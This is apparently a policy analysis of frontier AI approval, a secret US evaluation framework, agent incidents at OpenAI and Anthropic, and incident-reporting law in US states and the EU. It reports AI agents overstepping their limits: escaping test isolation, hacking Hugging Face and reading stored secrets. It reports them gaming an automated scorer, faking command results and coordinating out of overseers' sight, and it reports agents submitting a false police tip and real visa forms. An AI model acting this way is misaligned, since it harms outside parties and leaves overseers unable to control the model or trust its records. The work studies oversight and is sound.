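Carpenter and Ezell find several problems with copying the drug approval system, including how to define the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model keeps changing after release, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need new approval. Fable and Mythos illustrate the difficulty, since they were one model with different safeguards, and officials restricted them together but released them separately.

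A deeper problem is that nobody may be able to assign reliable probabilities to the harms of frontier AI, or even list them all. Drug regulators, by comparison, have decades of experience with liver damage and know how to measure it. Red-teamers deliberately attack a model to look for weaknesses, but they mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

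An AI model can also pose risks without being released, unlike a drug that fails its trials, which usually goes unused and harms nobody. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or build a similar model elsewhere. Refusing permission to release the model would not prevent that, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some developers should need approval earlier, for example before a very large training run.

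Finally, regulators have to know that a model exists and what its tests showed. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, doctors and patients, while an AI company can test a model privately. Very large training runs use so much computing power that regulators might detect them through data centres, but many later changes to a model need far less. Even the FDA doesn't always get the studies it was promised. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

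Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions necessary for AI approval may develop, but that governments should learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods before copying the FDA. They consider the link between the tests and the decision the part of the drug system most worth keeping, because it gives companies a reason to produce evidence.

### The case for compulsory approval and the objections

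Supporters of compulsory approval usually argue first that some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, can't be undone. Compulsory approval also makes the company produce the evidence, and the company knows most about its model and profits from the release. The events of June suggest that a government worried enough about a model will intervene with or without a proper procedure, which is a practical reason to have one. Anthropic itself argued that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

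Libertarian critics reply that lawsuits and companies' own rules can control the risks without a licence. The chatbot cases give reason to doubt this, since they often settle privately and reach court only after someone has died. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval coexists with other forms of regulation in many industries, so governments can use more than one.

Delay is a more serious objection. The shutdown took Fable away from people who used it to defend computer systems as well as from potential attackers, and over 100 cybersecurity researchers protested. This resembles the drug lag, though a 30-day limit keeps the harm from delay much smaller than in drug regulation. A review this short is better suited to measuring dangerous abilities than to estimating how often an agent will misbehave.

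Another objection is that no model could meet a strict standard. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thinks a model that nobody can jailbreak is unattainable at present. Anthropic warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a regulator could instead assess how much a model and its likely jailbreaks add to what attackers can already do.

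Approval may also protect large companies from competition. The established laboratories have lawyers and contacts in Washington, and they can shape the rules they must follow. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework that followed Trump's order. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) describes critics' fear that secret rules will give some companies a head start. Publishing the rules would reduce this advantage without abolishing the review.

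A US licensing law would probably face a First Amendment challenge too, although courts might still allow it. Export controls also have legal problems. Reddie explains that they normally apply when technology crosses a border, whereas Fable's weights stayed on servers and foreign users only sent requests to the model.

A law with published tests and reasons would probably have produced better evidence than the improvised shutdown did. The objections are strongest against a demanding FDA-style system meant to establish a model's overall safety, which current tests can't do. They are weaker against a limited check that models must pass before release, covering a few dangerous abilities that testers can measure.

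### What a secret review can tell outsiders

The administration finished its framework by the August deadline and showed it to a group of companies on 4 August, but did not plan to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies not at the briefing had to decide whether to join a process they hadn't seen.

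Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to Curi, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Companies must keep a covered model in a high-security environment during the review and log who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final release. Reviewing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to what the public will use but leaves less time to fix anything the reviewers find.

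The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap because a check before release is especially valuable for these models. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. The exclusion makes some practical sense, since Kahn notes that the most capable open models are Chinese and an American review could not easily stop their release. Outsiders can also test an open model freely once it is out, which makes up a little for the missing review.

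Parts of a cyber benchmark are worth keeping secret because companies could train their models to do well on published questions, and some of the answers could help attackers. A secret review can also make people safer even if they never learn what it found. Trump's order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, so a flaw that a model finds during early access could be patched before criminals discover it.

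Outsiders learn very little about the model from the review, though. A doctor can look up the evidence required for a drug's approval, but someone choosing an AI agent learns, at most, that officials didn't object to its release under a threshold they haven't disclosed. Outsiders also can't use a classified result to check the company's claims. By contrast, the FDA's public figures on Vioxx included three heart attacks that were missing from the published paper.

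American reviewers could publish their test results, as AISI did for its break-in tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, and state roughly where the threshold lies, while keeping the tasks themselves secret. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed strengthening the order so that trust in AI systems would depend on evidence people can verify.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American models could become unavailable to AISI, whose published tests have given outsiders some of their best evidence about those models.

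## Incidents during testing and internal use at OpenAI and Anthropic

A review before release covers only the models a company plans to release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

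### Three warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, as is common in capability tests. Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the other agents and from the open internet.

An OpenAI technical report published on 26 August describes three earlier occasions when the company's staff noticed agents getting around such limits. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software tool as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The agents were using the same tool to exchange messages and move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

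On 4 July the agents' activity caused the tool to stop working. Responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down and closed the gap the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through another route.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July, or understand why messages between agents mattered. One team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff in June. NHTSA had the same trouble with GM's ignition switch, when reports of a single fault were filed under several headings.

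OpenAI also found that agents' misbehaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. In July, its security team found a hole in a network and closed it, as security teams usually do. A researcher who studies model behaviour might have asked why so many agents were looking for holes, and whether they would look for another.

A mature high-risk industry would have treated all three events as near misses. OpenAI had two weeks to act between the June alert and the first break-in at Hugging Face. It now accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

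### How the break-in became public

Between 11 and 13 July the agents took some internal data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The company contacted the FBI and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

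On 19 July OpenAI's security monitor raised another alert, this time because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff began shutting the tests down about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Both companies then realised they might be investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

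OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to make the connection, and its staff had seen the first signs eight weeks earlier. It then told the public one day later, which is fast. OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to make the connection. If Hugging Face, the victim, had not investigated the attack, OpenAI would have found the credentials without knowing how far the agents had got with them.

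The details took longer to come out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes growing pressure on OpenAI by 24 July, when the company promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July. OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the company's full report followed three weeks later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's account included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report had no code and left out the exact instructions given to the agents.

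Hugging Face's records let outsiders check what the agents did there, much as Microsoft's crash data provided a check on CrowdStrike. The public has only OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June, though courts may eventually add to it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August and that other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

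### What the outside inquiry corrected

OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on the same day as the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a copy of the message board.

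They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The inquiry also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found its answer by cheating. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) and most other coverage had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. But the agents could already produce the answer to any of their tasks. They had worked out how within four hours, according to Greenblatt's shorter post about the findings (2026).

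Storing the answers more securely would not be enough to solve the problem, because agents that try to disguise their cheating also have a reason to tamper with the records that people use to supervise them, and these agents tried. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. All of these were small and obvious experiments, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans, but a better version of this could mislead a human investigator. Unlike crash investigators, who can assume that a car did not rewrite its own data recorder, people who investigate AI agents have to check whether the agent altered the records.

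The inquiry also shows that agents' failures can be far from independent. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the board. Of the 533 active on it during the main part of the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in. One agent found a way in, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds then stopped what they were doing to use it. OpenAI would have learned little about this risk from thousands of trials in which isolated agents ran without incident.

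The test made cheating more likely. Agents can't break into an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs in the way the instructions require, so many agents had an impossible task, and some had enough computing time to keep trying for days. Customers' agents will also face impossible tasks, though usually with less time and with safeguards on. The incident is therefore good evidence of what such agents can do together, but only weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do it.

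### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the first warning and the break-ins at OpenAI itself on 19 July, when agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had handled the incident, whether its planned changes would help, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

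OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. In return, Wijk and colleagues could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They stated that it had not, except for the cuts they noted, such as information about how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. They also could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

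The three investigators had far too much material to read, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

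Readers criticized the investigation in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong. One thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow, and called it unacceptable to rely on a model that had joined the attack. Another argued that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Others defended the report as much better than having only the company's version. One of them noted that OpenAI had first offered two days, then let the team return twice when the data proved inadequate.

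The investigators, who took no payment, described most of these limits themselves. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and stressed the value of bringing in outsiders early. They argued that without AI they could not have covered so much material in the time they had.

The report is strong evidence of what the agents did that week. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. Many transcripts had gaps, but they concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They also published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But the inquiry provides no evidence about why staff let the test continue in June. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could not examine OpenAI's conduct, whereas even the review that Cruise paid for covered Cruise's own conduct and drew on 88 interviews.

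### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the prototype. It also tightened the isolation of its test systems and began writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must report to senior people and who decides whether to stop a test. It is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. This system would not have helped on 27 June, when staff answered the alert and decided to continue, so the rules about stopping tests are probably the more important change.

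The company has also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought. It believes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly and a monitor would not have had to read everything. More than 50 agents found the message board within hours of the first message. Suppose 20,000 agents were running at the time and a monitor read 1,000 of their transcripts at random. The chance of including at least one of those 50 would be about

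$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{50}{20{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 92\%.$$

The monitor would also have to detect the problem, and someone would have to act on the warning. Agents that tried to hide their plans would be harder to catch. METR announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### A German wiki and a false police tip

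OpenAI took months to disclose another incident, which involved a German wiki. It disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face much sooner, but only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and called the FBI. The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that people know about the severe failures inside OpenAI only because its agents happened to hack Hugging Face. The difference in timing is consistent with that argument, but two incidents are too few to prove it.

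One public incident can also lead other companies to disclose their own. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. They may have searched their records only after OpenAI's incident, or they may have already known and found it easier to admit once a competitor had.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during Anthropic's testing and internal use. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

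In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to ask where it came from. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The public found out in October.

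This tip apparently did no harm beyond wasting a little time, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Nobody could have expected the police to recognise that the tip came from an AI agent. Hugging Face, by contrast, had security staff and server records, and its attackers made thousands of attempts. When an agent fills in one form on someone else's website, only the company running the agent is likely to have a record that explains what happened.

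Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but the evaluations then give weaker evidence of how agents behave in real use. Imitation websites, like AISI's simulated computers, may make it easier for an agent to recognise that it is being tested, and they will lack some of the restrictions and errors found on real ones.

### Harm before release

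The prototype had no release date, so a rule that applied only at release would never have covered it. Reviewing the released model, GPT-5.6, would have helped little. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and the delay the government had requested ended on 9 July. Two days later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a model that neither the delay nor METR's evaluation covered.

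A duty to report harm to customers could also have missed the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face was an outside company, and the Philadelphia police had not asked Claude to do anything. A rule about harm to third parties might not have covered the 19 July break-ins at OpenAI either, although agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. The law may have similar gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype.

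Regulators in other fields sometimes regulate products before release. California requires a permit to test a driverless car on its public roads, as well as to carry passengers in one. The comparison with OpenAI's tests isn't exact, because a test car is meant to be on a public road and OpenAI's agents were meant to stay in isolation. Some of Anthropic's tests were much closer to a road test, because Anthropic had given the agents live access to the internet.

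METR had made a similar argument before the attack, in a January 2025 post on why testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, since models can be dangerous before they are released. In the spring of 2026 it tried an alternative in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it extensive non-public information. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. Some agents had escaped their test environments, invented results or tried to cover their tracks.

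The report came out in the same month that OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes regular assessments of this kind, covering a whole company, as much more promising than examining one model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments would cover prototypes as well as products. They would still have to be frequent, since less than seven weeks passed between the warning in May and the break-in at Hugging Face. The 44 incidents also don't show how often agents misbehave, because that would require knowing how many tasks they performed.

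### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Knowing why an agent misbehaved is more useful than knowing only that it did. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first statement, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also look for deception and for cooperation between agents, and ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned changes would remove the cause or only prevent a repeat of the same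 incident.

This would take far more access than Wijk and colleagues had in August. Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff, read complete transcripts and use AI to search the training data for earlier examples. The most thorough method is an ablation, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data. If the behaviour disappears, that part probably helped to cause it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner, after a narrower investigation.

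OpenAI's report contains some of the evidence such an investigation would test. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded after exploiting these weaknesses. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and part of that training took place while the unauthorised message board was in use.

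If this training caused the attack, better isolation would stop agents from getting out but would not make them less inclined to try. The same habits could appear in later models trained in similar ways, including ones the public uses. OpenAI has promised to penalise such behaviour during training and to test internal models for it. But the company itself identified the causes, chose the remedies and will judge whether they work. Outsiders cannot repeat its analysis.

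Companies have reasons to resist outside investigation. Training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, and every outsider with access to a dangerous model is another security risk. Careful record-keeping also creates documents that lawyers can demand later. Some of the access METR wants conflicts with a sensible response to an incident. Locking the prototype away made it safer but also stopped anyone from studying it. However, OpenAI kept the encrypted model, so investigators could still run it in a properly isolated system.

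Investigators would need the company's permission to examine such an incident. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate one. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. With those powers, investigators could ask why the test continued after 27 June, which the August inquiry could not address.

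## Incident reporting laws in US states and the European Union

METR could study the Hugging Face attack only on OpenAI's terms. But laws in California and the European Union require AI companies to report some incidents to the authorities, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. California's officials concluded that the attack did not qualify for mandatory reporting. OpenAI reported it to the EU, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

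### What California requires before release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from using models inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and a system card is enough.

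The law mostly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

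Developers don't need official approval before release. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. This is looser than the self-certification of American cars, because AI developers write their own standards. They can still face penalties for breaking their frameworks or making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

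One duty covers models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's prototype could have appeared in such a summary only if OpenAI had assessed it.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

After an incident, developers have to report only what SB 53 calls a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

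1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

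Under the first definition, a company does not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. The second definition sets a damage threshold of $1 billion, whereas $1,000 in damage is usually enough to require a report when another driver hits a driverless car.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers don't have to explain the cause or state how many times the model had run without trouble.

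Fines can reach $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). New York's fines can rise to $3 million for repeated violations. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so companies have only one to interpret, but an incident that falls outside the definition in one state falls outside it in all three.

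### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena compare the attack with the definition, element by element. They rule out the first three kinds of incident because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth kind, which applies only if every part of it is met.

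The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. Or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside inquiry published on 26 August found that the agents had aimed to fool an automated scorer and that some had faked the results of commands. This makes deception easier to argue, but the agents seldom seemed to be deceiving people, and a court might not regard a test's scorer as part of OpenAI's monitoring.

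The exception for evaluations probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test, because it applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking against assigned targets, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nonetheless describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

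Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded OpenAI's control, and the law lists both as routes to catastrophe. A developer would also have to accept that the incident showed a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of that. The statute doesn't say how large an increase is material, so a company that would rather not report could easily argue that the increase wasn't material.

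Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the publication that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow may have been right, but he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published the best evidence on deception. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it shows deception or greater danger, and that they are supposed to get those details from the report.

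A broader definition would have added little in July, because OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after realising that its agents were responsible, and disclosed more than California's form requires. California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. A duty to report would have been more useful in late May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, or after the German wiki incident, which OpenAI did not disclose for months. However, it is not clear that either of these events fits the definition.

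### The European duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must keep the model secure, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, and test it, including by attacking it. Article 55(1)(c) also requires the provider to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

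A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more precise deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack fits the five-day category well. But the code can't widen the legal duty to report, which still depends on the definition in the Act.

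An incident is serious under the Act if an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this attack, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

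Whether the duty applies could depend on chance details of the attack. The Act regulates models that companies put on the market. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public two days before the break-in, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a version of it. If all of them had run on the unreleased prototype, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the duty did not apply. The type of files the agents took could also matter, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Stealing customers' personal records might therefore qualify where stealing program code would not.

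Incidents involving several companies' agents would be harder still. Suppose one company's agent finds a password, a second company's agent posts it on a message board, and a third company's agent uses it to break into a hospital's network. The Act covers indirect causes, so all three providers might have to report the break-in. But the first two may never learn about it, and the third may not know where the password came from. Even if all three filed reports, someone at the AI Office would have to notice that they described the same event.

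### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to models, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is far higher than California's. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

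OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but did not report the incident with the German website. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company also filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the library in May and had apparently tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets the duty to report fairly narrowly, which seems a reasonable inference because the attack it did report was the most serious one known.

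Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient. By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked the companies how many incidents there have been, where those incidents affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

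These are good questions, but an effective reporting system would already have provided the answer to the first. The Commission can at least demand answers, whereas California's office has mostly had to wait for companies to decide that something was reportable.

### What the reports have told the public

The public has learned almost nothing so far from California's incident reports. Companies and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a website described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, Cal OES will send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information. The first is due in 2027.

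The record may be very short. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta judged that no agent's escape so far had clearly met the states' definition. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An empty record could mean either that no serious incidents have happened or that companies aren't reporting them. NHTSA's original order on driverless cars reduced this uncertainty by making companies confirm it each month if they had nothing to report. SB 53 has no such rule, although adding one would cost companies very little.

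The public has learned about incidents in other ways. OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google explained that the model had guessed login details it believed the test allowed it to use.

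*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

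Nobody was injured in any of these cases, so a law that requires reports only after an injury would not have covered them. Reports of these cases would still have been useful to other developers. For example, anyone testing an agent on practice websites would want to know that it might look for the real site when the copy breaks.

### Which incidents to report

Wei and Heim list seven dimensions of a reporting system, including the type of incident and how far a risk must have materialised before it is reported. The state laws are very narrow on both. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends requiring reports of near misses and covering models in training, testing and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would choose incidents by how much the government or the public could learn from them. They suggest including events that are unexpected,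 that show advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

The objection is that officials could receive more reports than they can read. Suppose customers start 10 million agent runs a day and one run in 10,000 includes a minor breach of a restriction. That makes

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 1{,}000 \text{ breaches a day},$$

about three times as many as the complaints that NHTSA's one overloaded screener received in 2014. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, wants reports of minor events to stay voluntary, and these numbers give its position some support.

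But a voluntary system would favour companies that keep quiet because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than its less cooperative rivals. Companies could instead report minor breaches as totals, and file an individual report only when an agent reaches an outside system that nobody authorised it to use. The Hugging Face attack, the Australian breach and the visa applications would all qualify. A company could apply that test within hours, without first deciding whether its agent was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. The test would miss some important incidents, such as an agent sabotaging its own developer's work, so it should supplement the existing four categories.

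### Regular reports and immediate ones

Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports for most events. These save companies time and, as METR has argued, remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. Only the most severe incidents need an immediate response from the police or other authorities. If a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, the company could send a brief notice and follow up later.

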